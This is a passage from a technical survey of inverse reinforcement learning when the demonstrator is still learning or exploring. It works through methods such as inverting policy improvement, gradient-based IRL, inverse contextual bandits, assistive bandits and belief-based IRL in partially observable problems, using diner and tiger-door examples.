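*Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* reports two experiments in which people showed both effects, and a hybrid of the two rules fitted their choices best. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found the same kind of mixture across two studies with 985 people. Those more prone to physical symptoms of anxiety used less directed exploration, so an observer who applies the average bonus to everyone will overcorrect for some people. The bonus may not always be positive, since people sometimes avoid uncertain options while exploring. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* investigates when and why they do this.

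These experiments work in the opposite direction from IRL, because the experimenter starts with the payoffs each person received, computes what an ideal learner would believe after them, and fits the weights. An observer who wants the reward function could use those weights, much as Ghosal and colleagues calibrated beta on tasks with known goals. But the weights are reliable only if the assumed beliefs are accurate. For example, a person who thinks that the kitchen changes its recipes will stay uncertain about a familiar dish when the ideal learner would not.

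### Payoffs that only the demonstrator sees

An observer in a restaurant sees orders, not enjoyment. To compute the likelihood, the observer then has to average over every sequence of payoffs that the demonstrator might have received, weighting each by its probability under the candidate reward function:

P(actions | R) = ∫ Π P(a_t | earlier actions and payoffs) · P(r_t | a_t, R) dr

Suppose the observer knows how the diner rated the lasagne but not the stew, which averages either 7 or 3. The diner chooses by softmax with a beta of 1. The stew order on the third Friday is equally probable in both cases because the diner hasn't tasted the stew yet. Averaged over the possible ratings of the stew, the lasagne order on the fourth Friday has a probability of 50 per cent if the stew averages 7 and 84 per cent if it averages 3, which favours an average of 3 by 1.7 to 1.

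If the observer could also see that the diner rated the stew 4, the rating alone would give 2.7 to 1, and the order that followed would add nothing. Further orders would reveal more about the diner's opinion of that one stew, but they could not reveal more about its true average than the rating does.

The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. If each meal is either good or bad, twenty meals have about a million possible payoff sequences. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the payoffs out and using the learner's improvement as evidence.

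### Inverting a policy improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob doesn't share a language with either of them, but he watches Alice get better. The question is whether he can work out the aim of the game well enough to beat them both.

The observer in this method sees batches of states and actions, each from one version of the learner's policy. It assumes that the learner moves from one version to the next by *soft policy improvement*. The learner works out the value Q₁ of every action on the assumption that it will follow its old policy π₁ afterwards, and then adopts

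π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

Q₁ includes a bonus for random behaviour, scaled by α, so the model treats exploration as a preference for randomness. Jacq and colleagues added the bonus because a learner that always took the best action would have a deterministic policy and would never be seen exploring.

Taking logarithms shows that α · ln π₂(a | s) equals Q₁(s, a) plus a term that depends only on the state. Q₁ contains all the later reward as well, so the observer has to remove everything after the first step. The result is

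r(s, a) = α · ln π₂(a | s) + α · γ · E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at the next state ]

Here, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the learner has changed its behaviour at the next state. Like the four reward functions that Giles and Chan built, the recovered and true functions may differ by *shaping*, which moves reward between steps without changing the best policy.

In a small grid where the best possible score was 5.68, a learner began by moving at random and then made one exact soft improvement, which raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer recovered a reward function from those two poor policies, and an agent trained on it scored the maximum. However, the observer knew both policies exactly, as well as α and how the grid worked.

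Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled moves per update and the wrong α (0.7 when the true value was 0.3).

| How the learner improved | Learner's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer usually beat the learner even when the learner used a different method. The results were similar for simulated robots. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score was −0.99, much worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer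 took lying on the ground to be rewarding. If so, the observer made the familiar mistake of treating a beginner's frequent behavior as its goal.

### Following the gradient

Requiring every change to be an improvement is a strong assumption, since people and many algorithms get worse at times while learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, replace it with an assumption about direction. The learner adjusts its policy parameters θ by a small step in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, although a step that is too large can still lower performance. The reward function is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω, so the gradient is a matrix G times ω:

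θ(next) = θ + learning rate · G · ω

The observer uses ordinary least squares to find the weights whose predicted steps come closest to the observed steps. If it sees only trajectories, it first fits a policy to each batch, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights until both converge.

For a diner choosing between two dishes, θ can be the log-odds of ordering stew. If p is the probability of ordering stew, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the gap in reward between the dishes. If the diner goes from ordering stew half the time to 45 per cent of the time, the log-odds fall by 0.2. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the start, a learning rate of 1 implies that the stew is 0.8 points worse than the other dish, and a learning rate of 0.1 implies that it is 8 points worse. A larger reward gap can offset a lower learning rate, just as larger rewards can offset a lower beta in the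 Boltzmann model. Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them.

They tested four learning algorithms in a grid with five kinds of area. Their observer recovered the reward weights for all four. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for one learner and needed more learning steps for two others. The gradient method also found a good reward function for Hopper, where the earlier method had failed. The choice of features helped. For Hopper, they were the distance moved and the size of the action, so the observer only had to find the balance between the two.

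Choosing features is hard when the observer doesn't know what the learner might care about. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a neural network for the reward function. The observer sees only trajectories and assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE with a small, known learning rate. REINFORCE is a gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

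One trajectory is too short to reveal a policy, so the observer bundles several consecutive ones and fits a single policy to each bundle. It then trains the reward network so that the rewards explain the change from each bundle's policy to the next. Larger bundles contain more data but mix more versions of the policy. In a 7-by-7 grid, Sivakumar and colleagues used bundles of 15 trajectories from a run of 5,000. A policy trained on the recovered rewards earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true rewards. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward function. When the observer's policy network had twice as many hidden units as the learner's, the average fell to 46.9.

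Their error bound for bundling guarantees little in this experiment. Its first term is 4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ), where B is the bundle size and ε is the largest change between consecutive policies. With their values of 15 for B and 0.999 for γ, the bound exceeds the largest possible error unless ε is below about 0.00002. But a policy that changes by 0.5 in any state over 5,000 trajectories must change by at least 0.0001 between some pair of consecutive trajectories.

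### A trial that makes things worse

A learner that tries an unfamiliar option usually expects a lower reward in the short run. For the diner with the uncertainty bonus, the probability of ordering stew rises from 54 to 67 per cent between the second and third Fridays. If the lasagne truly averages 6 and the stew 4, this lowers the diner's expected enjoyment from 4.9 to 4.7. The change is sensible, but it contradicts Jacq and colleagues' premise that each new policy is better than the last.

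Their formula also goes wrong here for another reason. A diner's order doesn't affect which dishes are on the menu next week, so the KL term is the same for both dishes, and the formula reduces to α · ln π₂(a) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann reading of the latest policy. On the third Friday, it assigns the stew a higher reward than the lasagne, although the diner's own estimate puts the stew a point lower. Soft policy improvement describes a learner that has nothing to find out about the rewards, because it evaluates its old policy correctly and just hasn't finished acting on the result.

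The gradient method produces the same error at first. With a learning rate of 1, the rise from 54 to 67 per cent implies that the stew is 2.1 points better, although the diner has eaten only lasagne. After the tasting, the probability of stew drops to 27 per cent, and least squares over both steps gives an estimate that the stew is 2.2 points worse. The observer corrects the error here because the diner reacts strongly to the tasting. If the record ends before the tasting, or consists mostly of first visits to new places, the trials dominate the estimate.

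Bundling has trouble with a trial for a different reason. If a diner is certain to order stew one week and lasagne the next, their policy has changed by the largest possible amount, so a bundle of two or more meals can't come from roughly one policy.

The learners in these three papers explored through randomness in their policies, which changes gradually, and none used an uncertainty bonus. For the simulated robots, Jacq et al. and Ramponi et al. started recording at the tenth update or later. Ramponi et al. explain that the first steps were too noisy. The good results therefore come mostly from learners past their most exploratory stage.

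### Inferring the payoffs and the beliefs

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, return to the full history and infer the missing payoffs. In a *contextual bandit*, the options change every round and have features that the observer can see. Their main example is allocating donated livers, where the decision-maker chooses among waiting patients each time an organ arrives. In their model, the decision-maker has a belief about how much each feature matters. It draws a set of weights from that belief, as in Thompson sampling, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with those weights. It then perceives a payoff and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

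The observer starts with a guess about the true weights and the decision-maker's initial belief, and repeats these steps:

1. It draws a sequence of payoffs that the decision-maker could have perceived, given the guess.
2. It computes the belief that those payoffs would have produced at each round.
3. It draws the weights that the decision-maker might have acted on, favouring those that explain the observed choice.
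4. After many such draws, it adjusts the guess to make them more probable.

The observer samples payoff sequences instead of summing over all of them. It doesn't need to know the demonstrator's initial belief, but it needs prior assumptions about that belief, because a demonstrator who avoids an option may have tried it and been disappointed or may have distrusted it from the start.

Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers choosing between two real patients for each of 500 organs. The table shows the error in the inferred weights, averaged over five runs. Guessing equal weights for all eight features gives an error of 0.48. "Later is better" refers to T-REX, a method that ranks demonstrations, here on the assumption that later choices earn more reward.

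| Simulated decision-maker | Expert assumed | Soft improvement assumed | Later is better | Inverse contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights from the start | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty bonus | 0.26 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| Best current estimate, no deliberate exploration | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.48 | 0.14 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.25 |

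When the learner follows an uncertainty bonus, Jacq and colleagues' approach does no better than assuming the learner is an expert. T-REX does far worse than guessing because the patients change from round to round. If later patients are sicker, payoffs can fall even as the decisions improve.

In the first row, the decision-maker knows the weights from the start, so the expert model is correct. Its error is still twice that of inverse contextual bandits, and its results varied widely between runs. Some of the advantage of inverse contextual bandits in the other rows therefore probably comes from the fitting procedure and not from modelling the learning.

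The method works as well on the bonus learner as on the Thompson sampler it assumes. In ordinary bandits, by contrast, mistaking one exploration rule for another can make the gaps impossible to recover. A likely reason for the difference is that an ordinary bandit offers the same options every time, while each new pair of patients poses a different trade-off between features, so the choices directly reveal the decision-maker's current weights.

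A simpler approach is to split the record into periods and fit a separate expert to each. For the Thompson sampler, this made the estimates of the decision-maker's changing beliefs worse. With five periods, the error was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for one expert over the whole record and 0.14 for inverse contextual bandits. Each period has less data, and fitting the periods separately ignores how beliefs in neighbouring periods are related.

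Hüyük and colleagues also give a version that assumes no learning rule, only that beliefs tend to change only slightly from one decision to the next. They applied it to 2,500 liver allocations from American records covering 1995 to 2020. In 2000, the inferred weight on INR, a measure of blood clotting, was the lowest of the eight weights. It rose after 2002, when a scoring system that relies heavily on INR came into use. It fell as exceptions to the score became more common and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The researchers gave the method no information about these events.

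That agreement suggests that the method can detect real changes in what people act on, but the changes followed new rules, so they provide little evidence about whether it can handle exploration. Hüyük and colleagues warn against running the method first and looking for explanations afterwards, and they don't claim that it identifies anyone's real intentions. This version traces how the clinicians' apparent priorities changed, but without the learning rule it gives no estimate of the true reward weights that they might have been learning.

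## What can be inferred when the learning rule is only partly known

Every method so far for recovering a learner's true reward function has needed a detailed assumption about how the demonstrator learns or explores. Often an observer can assume only that the demonstrator improves with time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how much an observer can infer about the reward function from that weaker assumption.

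In their setting, a learner chooses among K actions for T rounds and sees the reward of each choice, which is between 0 and 1. The observer sees only the choices. Before each round, the observer must name a reward function, and its errors add up over the run. The most lenient measure of error is the reward the observer would lose by taking the action that looks best under the function it named. Stricter measures compare the named function with the true one.

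### Copying the learner's last choice

Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's regret over T rounds is at most f(T), and that f(T) grows more slowly than T. It can do well on the lenient score by giving a reward of 1 to the action the learner took last and 0 to everything else. The observer's best action is then always the learner's previous one, so it suffers the same losses one round late. Its first guess is arbitrary and costs at most 1, which gives

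observer's total loss ≤ 1 + f(T)

This rule treats every exploratory action as a preference. Suppose the diner tries dish B once, finds that it is worth 0, and then eats dish A, worth 0.6, for the other nine meals. The observer would pick B for the second meal, just after the diner has rejected it. If the observer's first guess was also B, it loses 1.2 over the ten meals, while the diner loses 0.6. The observer's total loss stays small because a low-regret learner can't try bad options often.

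By the same argument, the observer can give the action it guessed most often as its final answer. Suppose there are two actions and the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is 86. The observer guessed that action at least 5,000 times and lost at most 87 in total, so the action is at most 0.017 worse than the best one.

For problems with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer copy the learner's last action in each state. They give a bound of the number of states plus f(T) and say that the same proof works. The proof probably needs a further assumption, because if a wrong first guess leads into a state with no way out, the observer can lose far more than 1 from that guess.

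### Why the other rewards stay hidden

Under this assumption, no method can guarantee to identify more than the best action. In the proof, a learner chooses the same one of two actions in every round. It has no regret if both actions are worth 0.5, or if the chosen action is worth 1 and the other 0. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so it must give the same reward estimates. Because the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, the observer's average error per round is at least 0.35 in at least one of the cases, however many rounds it observes.

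The result doesn't require a learner that never tries a second action and has low regret only because its first choice happened to be right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that each action gives the same reward every time, so a sensible learner could try each of the K actions once and then keep to the best. Its regret would be at most K − 1 under any reward function, and its record would still show only which action is best. Random rewards force a learner to sample for longer, but an explore-then-commit learner can still have low regret without its record revealing the gaps between the actions' rewards.

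### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer who can't single out one reward function can keep every one that fits the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for demonstrators who are all imperfect, without assuming a choice rule. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit on how far that demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, and rejects any reward function under which the shortfall would exceed the limit.

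Their demonstrators follow fixed policies and don't learn or explore. In a bandit, though, a limit on average regret per round is the same kind of limit. The diner who ordered B once in ten meals had an average regret of 0.06. If the observer knows that this is the limit, A may be better than B by up to 0.6, because eating B at one meal in ten would then give an average regret of at most 0.06. Or B may be better than A by up to 0.067, because eating A at nine meals in ten would give the same average regret. The true gap of 0.6 is at the edge of this range, which also includes a gap of zero. The Boltzmann-rational model with a beta of 10 gave a single estimate of 0.22.

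Several demonstrators can narrow the set of possible reward functions if they are ignorant of different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward function. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy model, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that model gives high rewards to places that demonstrators visit often, and few of them used any given portal.

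If the declared limits are wrong, the set may exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. When the demonstrator is still learning, this amounts to guessing how much reward it lost by exploring.

### A learner who never stops making mistakes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues can infer much more from a second kind of learner, which applies the Boltzmann formula to its current estimates. They assume that the estimates converge, in the sense that the learner's largest error in each round, added up over T rounds, grows more slowly than T, for example like √T.

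The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and inverts the formula. If p(a) is the fraction of earlier rounds in which the learner took action a, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) · [ log p(a) − average of log p over all actions ] + σ/K

Here σ is the sum of the true rewards, which the observer has to be given, as Guo and colleagues' observer was given the best arm's payoff. Suppose a diner with a beta of 1 has ordered lasagne 60 times, stew 30 times and fish 10 times, and the true rewards sum to 18. The formula gives estimated rewards of 6.83 for the lasagne, 6.14 for the stew and 5.04 for the fish.

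This is the ordinary Boltzmann reading of the whole record, with no correction for learning. It works in the long run because the learner's early mistakes become a smaller and smaller part of the record. Two errors remain in the meantime. Choices are random, so the observed frequencies differ by chance from the learner's average policy. The learner's average policy also differs from the one it would follow if it knew the true rewards. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error in any reward at round t is at most

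(2 / κβ) · √( 2 · log(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1) ) + (1/κ) · f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

The first term accounts for chance and the second for the learner's ignorance. The function f now bounds the learner's accumulated estimation error, and κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the true rewards. If f grows like √T, the chance term is larger.

The bound is very loose. For two dishes one point apart, with a beta of 1, 1,000 meals and an ε of 5 per cent, the first term is about 1.1 and the second about 0.12. The guarantee therefore allows an error larger than the one-point gap between the dishes. In practice, chance would usually shift each estimate by only about 0.04.

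The method also requires the learner to have tried every action, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The guarantee therefore applies only to errors after that point. Trying all of 100 equally likely actions takes about 519 rounds on average. A competent learner may take far longer. For example, at a beta of 10, someone choosing between two familiar dishes, one a point better than the other, would order the worse one about once in 22,000 meals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may stop being useful when there are many actions.

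They also remark that Boltzmann rationality is "not itself a model of learning or exploration". It describes an inability to pick the best option, so they also have to assume that the estimates converge. It could describe exploration if beta grew without limit over time, but the formula above needs a constant beta. At a fixed beta of 1, the learner orders the worse dish 27 per cent of the time for ever. The observer needs those orders to measure the gap between the dishes, but they also make the learner's regret grow in proportion to the number of meals.

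Their results for the two kinds of learner are below. The entries are the same with one state or several, except that the observer recovers action values when there are several states.

| What the observer wants to get right | Learner with vanishing average regret | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjecture |
| The Boltzmann policy that the rewards imply | Proved impossible | Conjecture |
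| The size of every reward | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

There is a proof for the hardest goal but only conjectures for the easier ones. When there is one state, a weaker form of the conjectures follows from the proved result. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The conjectures bound the total error at order β · √(K · T), which would also cover the early rounds and wouldn't grow when the learner rarely takes some action. Proving this bound for the implied policy would also prove the conjecture for the best action.

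### A user who can only accept or reject

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender system in which the demonstrator is a user who is offered one option at a time, such as a type of film. A user who accepts an option finds out how good it was, but the recommender sees only whether the user accepted or rejected it. The goal is to identify the best option with probability at least 1 − δ.

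The user keeps a confidence interval around each option's average payoff so far, with a half-width of

√( 2α · log(ρ · n) / m )

where m is the number of times the user has accepted this option and n is the number of acceptances overall. A larger α means a more exploratory user. The factor ρ can change from round to round in any way, as long as it stays within fixed limits, so the recommender needs only partial knowledge of the user. The user rejects an option only if its whole interval lies below that of some other option.

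Suppose α and ρ are 1 and the user has watched 64 comedies, with an average payoff of 2, and 36 documentaries. The half-widths are 0.38 for comedies and 0.51 for documentaries. The user will reject a documentary if documentaries have averaged below about 1.1, and accept it otherwise. So the user could accept a documentary when documentaries are much better than comedies, when they are clearly worse, or when the user hasn't seen enough of them to judge. A rejection shows that the user is confident something else is better, but not what it is.

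But the user may be confidently wrong, since with ρ at 1 each interval misses the true average with a probability of up to 2/n^α. When α is 1, that is at most 2 per cent after 100 acceptances and 0.02 per cent after 10,000. The recommender can reduce this risk only by giving the user more experience, because it can't ask the user to be more careful. Yao and colleagues build their method around this constraint.

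In the first phase, the recommender repeats an option until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and starts again once the user has rejected them all. It draws no conclusions about the options from these rejections and continues until the user has accepted enough recommendations, about 2K/δ for K options and an α of 1. In the second phase, it always offers the remaining option with the fewest acceptances, drops an option at its first rejection, and returns the last one left as its answer.

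With five options, the first phase needs 1,000 acceptances for a target of 99 per cent and 10,000 for a target of 99.9 per cent. A recommender that saw the payoffs could decide for itself how much evidence to require, and the number of acceptances it needed would grow only with log(1/δ), where δ is one minus the target. Raising the target from 99 to 99.9 per cent would then increase that number by about half.

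Yao and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid needing roughly 1/δ acceptances. The difficult case is when the best option's first payoff is so low that the user keeps rejecting it afterwards. The recommender sees one acceptance followed by rejections, just as it would if the option really were bad. The user will eventually try the option again, because its interval widens as the number of acceptances, n, grows, but the widening is slow. After 100 acceptances of other options, the half-width for an option tried once is about 3 standard deviations of a single payoff, and after 10,000 it is 4.3. The chance of a first payoff low enough to keep the option out for n acceptances shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the recommender has to wait for about 1/δ acceptances to bring that chance below δ.

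For other users, the time needed is of order 1/δ^(1/α). A more exploratory user recovers from bad luck sooner, but the second phase takes longer because the user tolerates inferior options. The recommender needs a rough estimate of α to set the length of the first phase. Underestimating α wastes time, while overestimating it may lead the recommender to treat rejections as reliable too early.

In simulations with 20 options, an α of 1 and a target of 99 per cent, this method found the best option in all 1,000 test problems, using 4,017 recommendations on average. A standard method that treats acceptances and rejections as independent payoffs used fewer recommendations, 3,223 on average, but succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time. Offering each option equally often and picking the one accepted most often succeeded only 47.6 per cent of the time, because users accept whatever they are unsure about.

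A number of recommendations that grows with 1/δ seems less necessary in typical problems. For less exploratory users, with an α of 0.8, the full method needed 29,895 recommendations. Cutting the first phase to about one trial of each option reduced this to 1,572, and the success rate was still 98.7 per cent. The long first phase mainly protects against an unlucky start, which random test problems seldom produce.

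### An observer who chooses what the demonstrator tries

Yao and colleagues' recommender influences what the user learns, but the user can refuse its recommendations. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the observer is a robot that makes the final decision. In each round, a person suggests an arm and the robot chooses which one to pull. Only the person sees the payoff, so the robot has to infer from later suggestions how the person liked the result.

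A robot that copies the person's most frequent suggestion does well if the person already knows the payoffs. If two arms' mean payoffs differ by 0.5 and the person suggests the better arm 90 per cent of the time, the robot's expected total regret is at most 1.25, however long they continue.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.5 and an untried one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. A greedy person always suggests the arm with the best average. If the first trial of the new arm pays 0, the person goes back to the known arm, and once the robot does too, neither will ever try the new one again. They then lose an average of 0.3 per round. A greedy person alone would also get stuck, but the robot could have prevented it.

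Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help a person choose among arms while knowing very little about how the person learns. The person only has to suggest the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. The robot pulls every arm repeatedly on a fixed schedule, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. The scheduled pulls correct the person's estimates, and the average regret falls to zero.

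To do better than that, the robot needs more informative suggestions. The clearest example is *win-stay-lose-shift*, a strategy for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The person suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. This is a poor strategy for a person acting alone. With two arms that give a 1 on 80 and 50 per cent of pulls, the person spends 29 per cent of all rounds on the worse one and never improves. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run the best available bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the person and robot together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of a near-optimal learner working alone.

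A robot can exploit such a code only if it knows the person is using it. In simulations, Chan and colleagues trained robots for different learning rules and then paired them with simulated people who followed other rules. The table shows how much reward the robot added over 50 rounds.

| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes epsilon-greedy learning | Robot that assumes the person knows the payoffs |
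|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Noisy upper-confidence rule | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

All four imperfect learners did better when the robot assumed epsilon-greedy learning. But a robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift left epsilon-greedy learners worse off by 0.60. Even the correct model slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the robot's imperfect training.

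Ignoring learning was also harmful when the observer only watched. For three of the five learning rules, an observer who assumed the person knew the payoffs gave the true payoffs less probability after seeing five choices among four arms than before. With the right model, the probability rose for all five rules, though hardly at all for Thompson sampling.

In another version, the robot in each round either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose, and it learns about the person's opinion only when it lets them choose. Robots trained to help a learner first pulled all the arms about equally so that the person got to know them, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept pulling the arm that seemed best. Robots trained on a person who already knew the payoffs skipped the first step. Like the robots that helped a learner, Yao and colleagues' recommender gives the user experience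 before it relies on the user's decisions.

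## Actions taken to find out the hidden state of the world

A prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and the demonstrator may open only one of them. A window shows where the prize is, but walking to it reduces the total reward by 1. The demonstrator knows what the prize is worth but thinks it equally likely to be behind either door. Guessing earns 5 on average. Looking first and opening the right door earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the demonstrator looks.

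An observer who assumes that the demonstrator already knows the right door expects it to go straight there and collect 10. On this assumption, the walk to the window loses a point, so it can be optimal only if being at the window is worth at least 1 to the demonstrator.

If the price of looking varies from day to day, the observer can estimate this imaginary reward quite precisely. The demonstrator will pay up to 5 for a look, because looking raises the expected prize from 5 to 10, so the observer concludes that the window is worth 5. But 5 is the value of the information, which depends on the situation. It rises to 10 if the prize doubles and falls to zero if someone labels the doors. An assistant that knew where the prize was and acted on the inferred 5 would still go to the window first, leaving the demonstrator with 9 instead of 10 every time.

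Longer records don't correct this mistake if someone hides the prize again each morning, because the demonstrator has as much reason to look on the hundredth day as on the first.

### Planning with beliefs

To model this demonstrator correctly, the observer replaces the state in the action value with the demonstrator's belief state b:

Q(b, a) = expected reward of a under b + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(b′, a′) ]

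Here b′ is the demonstrator's belief after acting and seeing the result. An action can now be valuable because it improves that belief. Looking through the window brings no reward, but it turns a 50 per cent belief into certainty, which makes the next action worth 10 instead of 5.

The information an action provides is often unreliable. In the tiger problem, a standard test of planning under uncertainty, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the sound comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses this problem with a discount factor of 0.75.

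A growl from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left from 50 to 85 per cent. Opening the right door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the demonstrator listens again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97 per cent

and opening the right door is now worth about 6.7. A growl from the right would instead have taken the belief back to 50 per cent. The best plan is to listen until one side is two growls ahead.

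### When the observer sees what the demonstrator sees

Choi and Kim's observer knows how accurate the growls are and what the demonstrator believed at the start. It also has either the demonstrator's complete plan or a record of everything the demonstrator did and heard. The observer can therefore calculate the demonstrator's belief at every step, and only the rewards are unknown.

When the observer has the demonstrator's complete plan, it looks for rewards that make this plan optimal. Because there are infinitely many other plans to compare it with, Choi and Kim consider only plans that differ from it at a single step, and compare them only at beliefs the demonstrator reaches. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, including one that assigns zero to everything, so the observer picks the one that favours the demonstrator's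 plan by the largest total margin, after subtracting a penalty that pushes unnecessary rewards towards zero.

In the tiger problem, this gave rewards of −1 for listening, −100 for meeting the tiger and 5.68 for the safe door, after an adjustment that doesn't affect behaviour. The true reward for the safe door is 10, but the same plan is optimal for both values. Choi and Kim describe another reward function that gets both doors right but gives listening a reward of 3.05. It is slightly closer to the true rewards than the recovered one in Euclidean distance (5.73 compared with 6.10). But a demonstrator with this second reward function would follow a different plan, which is worth 1.02 in true rewards instead of 1.93.

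Choi and Kim's Heaven/Hell problem is a larger version of the two-door problem. One end of a corridor is heaven, worth 1, and the other is hell, worth −1. The demonstrator doesn't know which is which, so it first visits a priest in a side passage who does. The observer recovered a reward function from the complete plan, and that function led to behaviour just as good as the demonstrator's. However, it gives a reward of 1 for particular moves in particular places, and Choi and Kim describe it as matching the demonstrator's route exactly. If any of those moves lead towards the priest, the function would still reward them after a sign pointing to heaven made the visit unnecessary. The inequalities therefore still allow an observer with the right beliefs to treat the search as valuable in itself.

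Choi and Kim also tried three methods that use recorded behaviour instead of the complete plan. In one setup, the observer could assign rewards only to heaven, to hell and to everywhere else as one group, so it could not give the priest a separate reward. Two of the methods matched the demonstrator's score of 8.64, and the third reached 8.49. When the observer could give each place its own reward, two methods still matched the demonstrator, but the third fell to 5.70.

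These calculations are slow because the observer has to solve a new planning problem for each reward function it considers. In a problem where a rover can inspect three rocks from a distance before sampling them, one method took more than eight hours and still recovered a reward function that led to very poor behaviour. Choi and Kim's test problems were relatively simple, which the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) attributes to this computational difficulty. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) gives the imitator a specification of the task in addition to the demonstrations, which helps when the demonstrator and imitator have different information.

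### When the observer has to guess the belief

An observer usually can't hear what the demonstrator hears. It can still keep track of which beliefs the demonstrator might hold. Suppose the observer can see that the tiger is on the left and watches a demonstrator listen twice. From the 85 per cent accuracy, it can work out the possibilities:

| Demonstrator's belief that the tiger is on the left | Probability | What the demonstrator does next |
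|---|---|---|
| 97% | 72.25% | Opens the right door |
| 50% | 25.5% | Listens again |
| 3% | 2.25% | Opens the left door |

If the demonstrator listens a third time, the observer learns that the first two growls disagreed and that the demonstrator's belief is back at 50 per cent. The observer includes the probability of this third listen, 25.5 per cent, in the likelihood. Different candidate values for the rewards or the demonstrator's hearing accuracy could give a different probability, so the observer can compare candidates without hearing the growls.

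Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, do the same for continuous movements, such as a person reaching for an object. Their method uses only the demonstrator's observed movements, without access to its perceptions, its beliefs or the signals it sends to its muscles.

This makes the likelihood hard to compute, because the next position depends on the belief, and the belief depends on everything the demonstrator has perceived so far. The current position alone isn't enough to predict the next one. But position x and belief b *together* are enough:

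(x, b) at the next step = g(x, b, noise)

The function g combines the demonstrator's plan, the physics of the movement and the rule by which it updates its belief. For each candidate set of parameters, the observer starts with a probability distribution over the demonstrator's initial belief and repeats four steps:

1. It uses g to predict the next position and the next belief jointly.
2. It averages over the possible beliefs to get the probability of each next position.
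3. It multiplies the likelihood by the probability of the position that the demonstrator actually reached.
4. It uses that position to update its distribution over the demonstrator's belief.

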